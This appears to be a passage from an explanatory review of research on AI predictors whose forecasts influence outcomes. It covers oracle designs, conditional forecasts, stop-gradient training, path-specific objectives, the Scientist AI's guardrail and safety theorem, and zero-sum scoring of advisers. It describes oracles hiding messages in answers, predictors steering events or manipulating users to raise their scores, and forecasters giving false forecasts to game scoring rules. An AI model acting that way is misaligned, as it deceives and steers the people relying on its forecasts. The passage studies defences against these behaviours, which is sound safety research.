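Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, must choose its answer from a fixed list, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. This protects people against persuasive arguments and hidden messages. An oracle choosing from ten round numbers, for example, couldn't spell out SUPERINT in the digits of a profit forecast.

People read every answer, and the developers score it on what happens next. Suppose the oracle must pick which of five shares will rise most in a week. One possible reward is (5 − rank) / 4, which gives 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last. The oracle could do well by naming a share that investors will rush to buy because of its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not people hear the oracle's choice.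 Limiting the oracle to "10%" and "90%" would prevent hidden messages about the bank, but the oracle could still choose the forecast that would probably destroy the bank.

Combining short answers can also be dangerous. An answer chosen from a list of 32 conveys five bits of information, and two such answers can convey 1,024 different messages. If developers can't check and score the first answer before asking for the second, two oracles could each provide half of a harmful message.

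### Forecasting for each possible response

Boeken and colleagues (2025) change the question rather than hide the answer. They ask for a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability for each of several circumstances. Climate scientists do something similar when they predict future temperatures for different levels of pollution.

Doctors could use conditional forecasts for the cancer and heart patients described earlier. Suppose they give radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours only if the predicted chance of survival is above 40%, and treat heart patients only if the predicted risk is above 20%.

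| | With treatment | Without treatment | Single forecasts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 20% | 50% or 20% |
| Heart attack, high-risk group | 15% | 40% | None |

For the cancer patients, a forecast of 50% leads the doctor to give radiotherapy and a forecast of 20% leads the doctor to withhold it, so either forecast comes true. For the heart patients, as before, no single forecast is correct. A conditional forecast, such as "50% with radiotherapy and 20% without", avoids both problems because it remains correct whatever the doctor decides.

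This works because the forecast affects survival only by changing the treatment. In symbols,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Here Y is the outcome, A is the treatment actually received, and do(F) means that someone issues forecast F. Given the treatment, the chance of survival doesn't depend on the forecast. A variable with this property, such as A, *separates* the forecast from the outcome.

Even among patients who get the same treatment, a forecast will still change the observed risk if it affects patients other than through treatment, and it may do so if a hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome. In the previous section's stroke example, half the patients had a worrying scan, and the risk without treatment was 50% for them and 10% for the others. If an alarming forecast leads doctors to treat everyone with a worrying scan, the untreated patients have a 10% risk. If a reassuring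 forecast leads doctors to treat nobody, the untreated patients have a 30% risk. The forecaster can correct this by giving separate forecasts for patients with worrying scans and patients with clear ones.

Boeken and colleagues proved that when we know which things can influence which, but not how, this separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. If the chosen variables don't separate the forecast from the outcome, at least one way these influences could work leaves no correct forecast. Others may still allow one, as the bank's three fixed points show.

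### Why the usual scores still fail

A forecaster may have a reason to mislead even when a correct conditional forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that we can apply to two treatments. In our version, the chance of recovery is 50% with treatment A and 25% with treatment B, and doctors choose the treatment with the higher forecast.

| | Honest forecasts | A understated |
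|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 50% | 20% |
| Forecast for B | 25% | 25% |
| Treatment used | A | B |
| Patients who recover | 50% | 25% |
| Average squared error | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Understating how well treatment A works improves the forecaster's accuracy score and halves the number of recoveries. Nobody could detect the false forecast from the records, because nobody gets treatment A.

Boeken and colleagues also proved that when doctors respond to forecasts in certain ways, the usual scoring rules reward false forecasts even for the treatment the doctors use. Suppose an operation has a 10% risk of complications and the alternative has a 50% risk. Because of a programming mistake, the hospital's software approves the operation only if its forecast risk is exactly 12%. An honest forecaster's patients therefore get the alternative, and the forecaster's average squared error is 0.25. A forecaster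 who reports 12% gets the operation approved and has an error of about 0.09. Few hospitals would use such a rule, but it shows that separation alone doesn't guarantee honesty.

One proposed remedy rewards the forecaster mainly for good outcomes. In the two-treatment example, the forecaster gets one point if the patient recovers, plus a small bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − squared error), an honest forecaster scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 on average. Understating A's recovery rate scores only about 0.41, because fewer patients recover. Exaggerating it to 70% leads doctors to the right treatment but scores about 0.64, slightly less than honesty.

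The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two treatments, so whoever sets it must know roughly how large that difference is. Doctors must also always choose the treatment with the best forecast outcome. For an AI oracle, this remedy has another drawback, because it rewards the system for pursuing an outcome. Rubi and Johannes point out that asking an oracle to choose the better of two self-fulfilling predictions brings back the problem of specifying what is good for people, which developers had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

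The other remedy is the score described earlier, which measures only a forecaster's error, minus the part due to chance. For conditional forecasts, an assessor calculates the score separately for each treatment, using at least two patients per treatment, and averages the results, weighted by number of patients. The forecaster then no longer gains by leading doctors to the more predictable treatment. But in the example with two treatments, a forecaster who understates A and one who reports honestly both have an expected error of zero. The score can penalize the false forecast only if some patients get treatment A.

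Conditional forecasts also solve the problem of endless retraining, as long as every treatment is sometimes used whatever the forecast. The ordinary heart attack model kept switching between 40% and 15% when it was retrained. With enough data, a suitable conditional model would learn the correct risks with and without treatment in one round of training, and later rounds wouldn't change them. A hospital that strictly followed a treatment threshold would lack the data to do this.

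### What each approach gives up

Conditional forecasts are more useful when the reader controls the condition. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know the risk under each option, but a counterfactual oracle would give only the risk under the treatment the doctor would have chosen without its answer.

Conditional forecasts are less useful when the condition depends on what other people do. A driver choosing a route wants to know whether others will take the main road, but a public forecast would change how many do. A counterfactual oracle gives a single probability of a jam, but only for a morning on which nobody reads its forecast.

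A forecaster making conditional forecasts must know every important way a forecast could affect the outcome, and Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to justify claiming that a condition covers them all. Erasing an answer before anyone reads it blocks every effect of reading it, including effects nobody has thought of, but people must sometimes go without the answer and let events take their course.

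## Training a predictor without rewarding its effects

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. Developers could instead let people read every answer if they changed how the system learns. When the training program adjusts a forecast, it can treat the outcome as fixed, as if any other forecast would have led to the same outcome. The forecast then moves towards what happened, but the system isn't rewarded for having caused it.

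### Deleting one term of the gradient

Most machine learning proceeds in small steps. At each step the training program calculates a *gradient*, the rate at which the score would rise if the forecast were slightly higher, and moves the forecast in the direction that improves the score. If a forecast p changes the actual chance f(p), it affects its own score in two ways, so the gradient has two terms. For the quadratic score they are

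4 × (f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) × f′(p)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the response function, or how many points the actual chance moves for each point added to the forecast. The first term rewards fitting the outcome, so it is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when the forecast is too high. The second term rewards moving the outcome towards whichever side the forecast favours. In the film example, the only fixed point is 60% and f′(p) is 0.4.

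| Forecast | Fitting term | Steering term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| 70% | −0.24 | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| 80% | −0.48 | +0.48 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.72 | +0.64 | −0.08 |

Training on the sum raises an honest forecast of 60% to the exaggerated 80% that scored best, while any forecast moves to 60% if only the fitting term is used.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) analyses training that leaves out the steering term. Developers can do this with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating the gradient. Often they don't need to add one. If they publish a forecast, wait for the outcome and adjust the forecast towards it, the average adjustment already equals the fitting term. Reinforcement learning instead estimates the sum of the fitting and steering terms.

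For the quadratic score, the fitting term is zero only where f(p) = p, so if training settles on a forecast between 0% and 100%, that forecast must be a fixed point. Treutlein and colleagues also describe this as a game between two parts of one system. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the other's beliefs, and the other updates its beliefs to account for that forecast. The game is in equilibrium only when the forecast and the beliefs agree.

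The starting point and the details of the training method determine which fixed point the system reaches. For the bank, as with the newspaper that kept correcting its forecast, starting below 60% leads to 10% and starting above 60% leads to 90%. Small steps can also reach a fixed point when full corrections don't, because they move nearby forecasts towards any fixed point where the slope of the response function is less than 1. When f(p) = 1 − p, full corrections starting at 80% alternate forever between 20% and 80%. Moving only a quarter of the way each time gives 65%, 57.5% and 53.75%, which approaches the fixed point at 50%.

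Dividing influence among many forecasters has a similar effect. Treutlein and colleagues model a prediction market whose published forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. If 100 traders with equal weights forecast the film's chances, each trader's best report is wrong by only about 0.04 percentage points, compared with 12 for a single analyst. Each trader has too little influence to gain much from exaggerating, as long as the traders don't act together.

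### Cutting a path in a causal diagram

A stop-gradient removes the reward for any influence on the outcome, but developers may want to remove only some of it. A news site might let its recommender win readers' loyalty, but not change their tastes so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to reward one kind of influence without rewarding the other.

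In a causal diagram, each arrow means that one thing influences another. In the diagram for a news site's recommender, one chain of arrows runs from the recommendation through the reader's loyalty to the reward for clicks, and another runs from the recommendation through the reader's tastes to the same reward. The recommender can have an incentive to control tastes only because of the second chain. Under the test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), it has such an incentive if it would matter whether the system could choose its effect on tastes separately from all its other effects.

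A *path-specific objective* leaves a recommendation's effect on the reader's tastes out of the reward. The training program estimates what those tastes would have been under some default, such as random recommendations, and calculates the reward as if the reader had them. Recommendations still change readers' tastes, but the recommender isn't rewarded for the change.

In a toy example, an agent gets points for reaching an ice cream. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but a person standing by a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the reward calculation holds the person's position fixed, pushing adds no reward, so the agent takes the long route. It still takes the short route if the person falls in for some other reason, but it has no incentive to make that happen.

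The default also determines which forecast a predictor learns to give. In the film example, the chance of a profit is 40% if nobody reads a forecast. If the default is to publish nothing, the predictor learns to forecast 40%, as the counterfactual oracle does. A stop-gradient instead treats the chance that the current forecast produces as fixed, so the predictor learns to forecast 60%, which is correct when people read it.

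Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where selecting the most successful recommenders had increased the changes in users' interests. They still selected the highest-scoring recommenders, but calculated the scores as if users' interests had stayed the same or had followed a default. Over 100 runs, interests changed less than under ordinary selection, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer.

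However, even a recommender that chose topics at random changed users' interests, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders changed them faster by showing the same topics more often. The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to be bad, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically, but they don't know how to prove it. If the articles that interest a reader most also happen to be radicalising, a recommender can radicalise that reader without any incentive to do so.

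Developers also need an accurate diagram and a way to estimate what would have happened under the default. Experiments alone generally can't provide that estimate when effects build up over several steps, but a simulation can. Someone must also decide which effects the reward should ignore, which is partly an ethical choice.

### What the Scientist AI would learn from

The nonprofit LawZero is developing the most ambitious design of this kind, the Scientist AI, under its scientific director, Yoshua Bengio. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety argument for the design. The Scientist AI's main component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "disinterested" because its training is meant to give it no preference about the effects of its answers.

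Ordinary language models learn by imitating text, and people often write to persuade or deceive. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the training text as records of who claimed what. "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a named source made this claim on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would appear as facts. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, explain that if the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making them without necessarily agreeing with them. By the same reasoning, the system would treat novels about murderous computers as evidence about what novelists write, rather than as examples to copy.

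The Predictor still has to learn which claims are true. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could explain the records, and must always include the possibility that a claim is true. If a thousand doctors write that a drug works, one explanation is that it does, and another is that its manufacturer paid them. The Predictor assigns a probability to each. Bengio and colleagues expect true explanations to do well because one fact can explain many records from different sources.

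They consider the objection that a system trained mostly on claims might not learn what it means for something to be a fact, especially outside mathematics and science. They reply that the Explainer forces the Predictor to practise judging the truth of every kind of claim, but they present this as an assumption that needs testing. Recording "torture is wrong" as someone's statement also avoids having to decide whether moral claims can be true, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will get them right.

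The target of training is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability of a statement after weighing every hypothesis by its initial plausibility and by how well it explains the data. Suppose 80% of patients recover if a drug works and 50% recover if it doesn't, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If 8 of 10 patients recover, that result is about 6.9 times more likely if the drug works than if it doesn't, so the probability that it works rises to about 87%. The predicted chance of recovery for the next patient is 0.87 × 80% + 0.13 × 50%, or about 76%.

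This figure depends only on the starting probabilities and the data, not on what a doctor does after reading it. No one could calculate the posterior exactly over all the hypotheses that language can describe, so the network would have to approximate it.

### Keeping consequences out of training

The Predictor would train on a fixed dataset. Training could not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and keeping whichever version forecasts best after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers.

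The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. Suppose a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals whatever probability the system announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. The system could steer the counter towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and every forecast would be correct.

Only the forecasts distinguish up from down here, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two directions as mirror images. If it gives a 75% chance of moving up when the counter is at −5, it must give 25% when the counter is at 5. The steering system gives 75% in both places, so it breaks the rule. But a system that steered the counter towards 0 would satisfy the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule allows this. How much protection it gives depends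 on how many such symmetries exist in the real world, which they do not settle.

### Choosing which answer to publish

The Predictor treats publishing a forecast as an action. If a well-informed analyst announces a 90% chance of a bank run, the announcement is evidence that the bank is in trouble. If someone announces 90% without looking at the bank's books, the figure is not evidence about the books, but it can still frighten depositors. The Predictor must answer questions about the second kind of announcement, such as how likely a run would be if the system announced 90%.

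Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking such questions during training for many possible announcements, including ones the system would not choose. They say that ensuring accurate answers remains an open problem. For each real question, people can observe what happens after only one of the possible announcements.

Separate program code, called the *scaffold*, then looks for a forecast that would be correct once announced. For the bank, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested a rule that ignores consequences and picks the least committal forecast. That would be 60%, the closest to even odds, and the bank would then probably suffer a run. Ignoring consequences at this stage makes the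 system more neutral but leaves the depositors worse off.

If no announcement would be correct, the scaffold can choose the one with the smallest error. On the commuters' road, it would announce a 50% chance of a jam, and the actual chance would be 20%.

A *guardrail* then withholds the answer if publishing it would raise the risk of a harmful event by more than a set limit. Developers specify the event, and the Predictor estimates how much publishing the answer would raise the event's log-odds, compared with publishing nothing. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the event is a bank run, which has a 10% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. Announcing 90% would raise that chance to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81 and adds about 4.4 to the log-odds. If the limit is 0.5, which lets the odds rise by about 65%,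 the guardrail withholds the forecast. Announcing 10% leaves the risk unchanged, so the guardrail allows it.

This assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. If the system withholds a sepsis warning, a patient could die. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### What the safety theorem bounds

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm could defeat it. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor. It counts a Predictor as *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. At every step of training,

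chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

We group randomly initialised networks by how far their answers are from the posterior, as measured by the training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

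Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental health chatbot's messages. Gradually harming 100 users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

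This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is reassuring almost entirely because it treats errors as independent, and a single flaw can cause many errors in a neural network. If one network in 1,000 couldn't recognise gradual manipulation, that flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and R would be at least one in 1,000. According to the paper's own appendix, the argument for rarity could fail if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

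The argument for a small C is that no training signal favours dangerous Predictors. They could still become more common by accident if they shared some feature that training favours for other reasons. Consequence-invariant training therefore removes the most obvious cause of a large C but doesn't guarantee that C is small. Researchers could test the claims by searching for dangerous networks among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

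Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that needs neither number. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But developers would still have to show that this is safe enough, because acceptable risks from individual answers could add up to a large one.

The safety argument doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between several Predictors. Its test for danger also uses the posterior, so a hazard that isn't evident from the data wouldn't count.

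It also doesn't cover agents that use the Predictor. Critics object that useful AI has to act, for example by running experiments and gathering information. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do this, which keeps the system's goals in code that people can inspect. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July 2026 paper leaves that case to future work.

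A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also finds a philosophical difficulty in the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The second objection doesn't apply to the July paper, because its Predictor does model the effects of its own answers. The first objection is harder to dismiss as long as the safety of the scaffold is still an open question.

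The network might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. AI safety researchers call extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and that training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. They accept that knowledge the network can't express in language could still go unnoticed.

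### Problems that remain without the reward

A forecast can do great harm even if training never rewarded its effects. Stop-gradient training that starts with a 70% forecast for the bank will probably still destroy the bank. Armstrong's self-confirming profit forecasts could also close a healthy company without any reward for steering the outcome.

Treutlein and colleagues think it is still safer for a system to reach a fixed point by accident than to choose one in pursuit of an unintended goal. That seems right, but which fixed point it reaches may not be random, because the starting forecast usually comes from past data. For instance, a model trained on comatose patients whose doctors withdrew life support will start out predicting poor outcomes and may continue to do so. The Scientist AI's scaffold could compare the possible answers before publishing one, but only if the Predictor could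 accurately predict what would happen to patients under each.

Later training data also contain the effects of earlier answers. Bengio and colleagues allow the next dataset to include the results of published forecasts as ordinary observations. So if a newspaper trained a new predictor every year on the previous year's bank runs, the forecasts could climb from 70% towards 90%, even if the newspaper never rewarded a predictor for its effects.

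Recording each forecast alongside the outcome would help a later predictor allow for the forecast's effect, but only if similar banks had sometimes received different forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding staged cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, so that the Predictor can learn about such effects. Nobody has shown that what it learned from staged cases would apply to a real bank.

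Developers can also reintroduce the reward for influence when they choose between models. Treutlein and colleagues warn that searching for the training settings with the best scores would favour methods that bypass the stop-gradient. A developer can avoid this by comparing models only on old data, as the Scientist AI design requires, but customers may not be so careful. If two companies forecast different but similar films, the exaggerating company averages 0.536 and the honest one 0.520. Customers who compare these scores might choose the exaggerating company, even if neither company selected its models for their influence. Comparing the companies on sealed forecasts would remove this advantage.

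Nobody has yet built a full-scale Scientist AI. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, and the July paper sets out what rewriting the training text must achieve but does not give a finished method. The evidence for path-specific objectives is also small in scale. The simulated news site had ten types of user, and its recommenders were networks with a single layer of 100 units.

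Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making an AI honest only requires changing the training objective and the way developers process the data. Those changes could be expensive, because the design calls for a new network instead of one that has already learned to imitate people. Wiblin reports critics' concern that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing so quickly and are so expensive to match. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment of training an existing language model further with their objective and rewritten data, then testing whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

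## Forecasts that decide which option is chosen

The training methods in the last section aim to produce a predictor that doesn't raise its score by influencing events. Another approach is to assume that a predictor will try to maximize its score, and to change the scoring rule so that honest forecasts score highest. Most of this work covers forecasts that affect events only by helping someone choose between options.

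Suppose a company can fund project A, which has a 60% chance of success, or project B, which has a 10% chance. It asks an adviser to forecast each project's chance of success, funds the project with the higher forecast, and pays the adviser according to the quadratic score. Nobody finds out how the other project would have done, so the company can score only the forecast for the project it funded.

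| | Honest forecasts | A understated |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 60% | 5% |
| Forecast for B | 10% | 10% |
| Project funded | A | B |
| Adviser's average score | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |

As in the earlier example with two treatments, the adviser earns more by getting the more predictable option chosen, even though here that option will probably fail. Nobody tests the false forecast, because it is about the option that was not chosen.

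*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the one that scores best is exactly 70%, which is just low enough for the unit to withhold the extra care. If the unit instead asks for separate forecasts with and without extra care, the predictor scores best by correctly forecasting 90% without it and falsely forecasting more than 90% with it. In both cases the unit withholds the extra care, and 90 of every 100 such patients die instead of 20.

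### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999. A decision-maker opens a prediction market for each option, where traders forecast what will happen if she takes it. The decision-maker then picks the option with the best forecast, pays out on that market and cancels the others.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a trader could exploit this. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the markets give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader knows that solar's chance is really 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. Traders earn the difference between their own forecast's score and the previous one's. If this trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, so the trader earns nothing.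 If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the correction earns an average of 2/9 of a point. The company then has a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no *symmetric* scoring rule can ensure that a single adviser reports honestly on the best option and gets it chosen. A symmetric rule gives the same scores if "success" and "failure" swap places. With two outcomes, the reason is the same one that made extreme fixed points score best. A symmetric, strictly proper rule gives a higher expected score the further an honest forecast is from 50%, so the adviser always expects a higher score from project B than from project A.

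A symmetric rule is attractive because nobody has to specify which outcomes are good. An asymmetric rule, however, solves the problem when there are two outcomes. Under the one that gave the newspaper a reason to bring about a bank run, the adviser expects a score of 0.6² = 0.36 from A and 0.1² = 0.01 from B. But that rule rewards the adviser for making success likely, whatever the company has counted as success.

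### Taking every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues keep the scores neutral between outcomes and instead give up always choosing the best option. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the adviser's score by the probability it had of choosing the option it took.

Suppose the company funds the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest adviser expects

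0.95 × (0.52 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.82 / 0.05) = 1.34

An adviser who falsely rates A at 5% still expects 0.82 from the forecast for B, but the forecast for A averages −0.085, so the total falls to 0.735. Because the division cancels out the probabilities, each forecast counts in full however rarely the company tests it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

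They prove that a decision market can't provide this incentive unless every option has some chance of being chosen, because traders have no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will test. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) finds that traders don't need to know the exact chances in advance, as long as they trust that none of them is zero.

The company's overall chance of success falls only from 60% to 57.5%, but the harm can be much greater elsewhere. An intensive care unit that used this method would have to withhold life-saving care from some patients at random. Choosing the bad option less often makes the scores more extreme. If the company funds B 5% of the time, an honest forecast for B scores 19.6 when B fails and −12.4 when it succeeds. At 0.1% of the time, those scores become 980 and −620. Hudson adds that training an AI this way would take enormous amounts of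 data, since the unlikely options would rarely be tested. Decision-makers also often can't commit to following a random draw that picks a terrible option. If advisers expect them to back out, they no longer have a reason to be honest about that option.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on how well they predict an observable proxy for each option's consequences. For example, the company could have independent reviewers grade both projects and ask advisers to predict the grades. It could then score both forecasts and always fund the better project. But the forecasts would be only as useful as the grades.

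### Paying the adviser from the result

The company could instead give the adviser a share of the project's profits, so that the adviser would want the company to choose the best project. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from some special cases, every proper way of paying a single adviser for a recommendation amounts to giving or selling the adviser such shares.

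The company can also learn how good the adviser thinks the project is by selling the adviser shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the company sells the first share for 1 cent, the second for 2 cents and so on. If the adviser recommends A and values each share at 60 cents, the adviser buys 60 of them. They cost $18.30 and are worth $36 on average, for an expected profit of $17.70. If the adviser recommends B instead, each share is worth only 10 cents to the adviser, who buys ten and expects a profit of 45 cents. The adviser therefore recommends A, and the company can infer from the number of shares bought that the adviser gives A a 60% chance of success.

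A decision-maker can't reliably get more detail this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if an adviser has a reason to recommend the best option, the only information the adviser can have a strict incentive to reveal is that option and its expected value. If the company also paid for accuracy about, say, the spread of possible profits, the adviser would favour projects whose spread was easy to predict. Under the quadratic score, for example, a good project with ten equally likely outcomes earns an honest adviser 0.1, while a project certain to end badly earns 1.

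When there are several advisers, the company must not let any of them profit from the project's failure by betting against it. It also can't pay them as a prediction market does, according to how much they change its mind. An adviser whose information makes no difference still gets paid.

Someone has to put a value on the result, which is easy for a company that only wants profit but much harder for a hospital that must compare death with survival with severe disability. The decision-maker only has to value the outcome that occurs, and can do so afterwards. Hudson raises a further problem with a related paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*. The outcome might change what the decision-maker values, or make the decision-maker unable to report it. For example, an AI whose reward depends on its user's satisfaction could gain by recommending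 something that makes the user easier to please.

### Two advisers in a zero-sum contest

Hudson's solution is to hire at least two advisers and score them against each other:

adviser's score = score of the adviser's forecast − average score of the other advisers' forecasts

Both terms use only the forecasts for the option that the decision-maker chose. The advisers' scores add up to zero, so the contest is *zero-sum*. If two honest advisers get the company to fund A, each scores 0.52 − 0.52 = 0 on average, and if they get it to fund B, each scores 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. Neither gains from the more predictable project, because it raises both terms equally.

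The company also needs a rule for when the advisers disagree. In Hudson's main result, the company accepts the more favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option whose forecast is best.

| Forecasts | Project funded | First adviser's score | Second adviser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| First adviser rates A at 5% | A | −0.605 | +0.605 |
| First adviser rates B at 90% | B | −1.28 | +1.28 |
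| Both rate A at 5% | B | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both advisers mislead the company and lose nothing by it. But either could gain 0.605 by switching to an honest forecast of 60% for A, because the company would then fund A and the other adviser's forecast would be badly wrong.

The general proof looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of forecasts from which no adviser can gain by changing theirs alone. Whichever option the decision-maker takes, no forecast has a higher expected score than an honest one, so an honest adviser always expects at least zero. Since the scores add up to zero, every adviser must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. That rules out two kinds of lie:

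- **Making a worse option look better than the best one.** If this gets the worse option chosen, another adviser can forecast it honestly without changing the choice, since the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast. The honest adviser then expects more than zero.
- **Making the best option look worse than it is.** Another adviser can forecast it honestly, which gets it chosen, and again expects more than zero.

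In every equilibrium, the decision-maker therefore takes the best option, and all the advisers forecast it honestly.

Hiring a second adviser isn't enough without the zero-sum score. If the company pays each adviser an ordinary quadratic score and both rate A at 5%, each expects to earn 0.82. An adviser who corrected the forecast would get A funded and expect only 0.52, so neither has a reason to tell the truth.

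Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these guarantees must be a zero-sum contest of this form, possibly with an added amount that depends only on the other advisers' forecasts. The proof doesn't apply to paying advisers in shares, because that isn't symmetric. The result suggests that developers are unlikely to create this incentive by accident, for example by letting forecasting systems compete for customers.

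In the contest, advisers have no reason to lie about options the decision-maker rejects, but they don't always have a reason to be accurate about them. If one adviser gives B a 0% chance, the other could try to punish the error by getting B funded, which would require forecasting a chance above 60% for B. Under the quadratic score, that forecast would lose more points than the rival's small error. Under the logarithmic score, the attempt would be worthwhile because a false 0% has an expected score of minus infinity.

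### Choosing at random among acceptable options

A decision-maker who wants accurate forecasts for more than one option can choose among several at random and, unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, give disastrous options no chance. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions on how the decision-maker randomises, the advisers forecast honestly for every option that has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker also gives each option the same chance as it would if it knew the truth. A hospital could therefore assign two reasonable drugs at random and learn about both without using a dangerous one.

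The decision-maker can also take the less favourable forecasts into account by averaging all the forecasts. This works with two advisers, but three or more might all understate the best option so badly that no single adviser could get it chosen by changing their own forecast. An earlier version of the paper, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), shows that averaging still works if the decision-maker occasionally leaves out one adviser at random.

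Another rule gives advisers a strict incentive to be honest about every option. The decision-maker takes an option on which the advisers disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the best. But this works only if the advisers know the exact probabilities. If even tiny errors make their forecasts differ, the decision-maker could take any option, however bad.

### Experiments with a simulated decision-maker

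Hudson tested the contest in a small simulation with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated decision-maker had random preferences and chose at random, but was more likely to pick options that looked better. Hudson trained models to forecast the outcomes and deliberately rewarded them for influencing the choice by keeping the steering term that a stop-gradient removes.

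The zero-sum models came in two versions. One competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other randomly switched off parts of its network to produce two slightly different forecasts, which competed against each other.

| | Ordinary score | Zero-sum score, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the options chosen | Rose the most | Rose |
| Accuracy across all eight options | Rose, then fell sharply | Rose |
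| Benefit to the decision-maker | Levelled off early | Kept rising |

Under the ordinary score, manipulation reinforced itself. The less accurate a model's forecast for an option, the more the model gained by steering the decision-maker away from that option. The model also had less incentive to correct the forecast if doing so would make the option more attractive.

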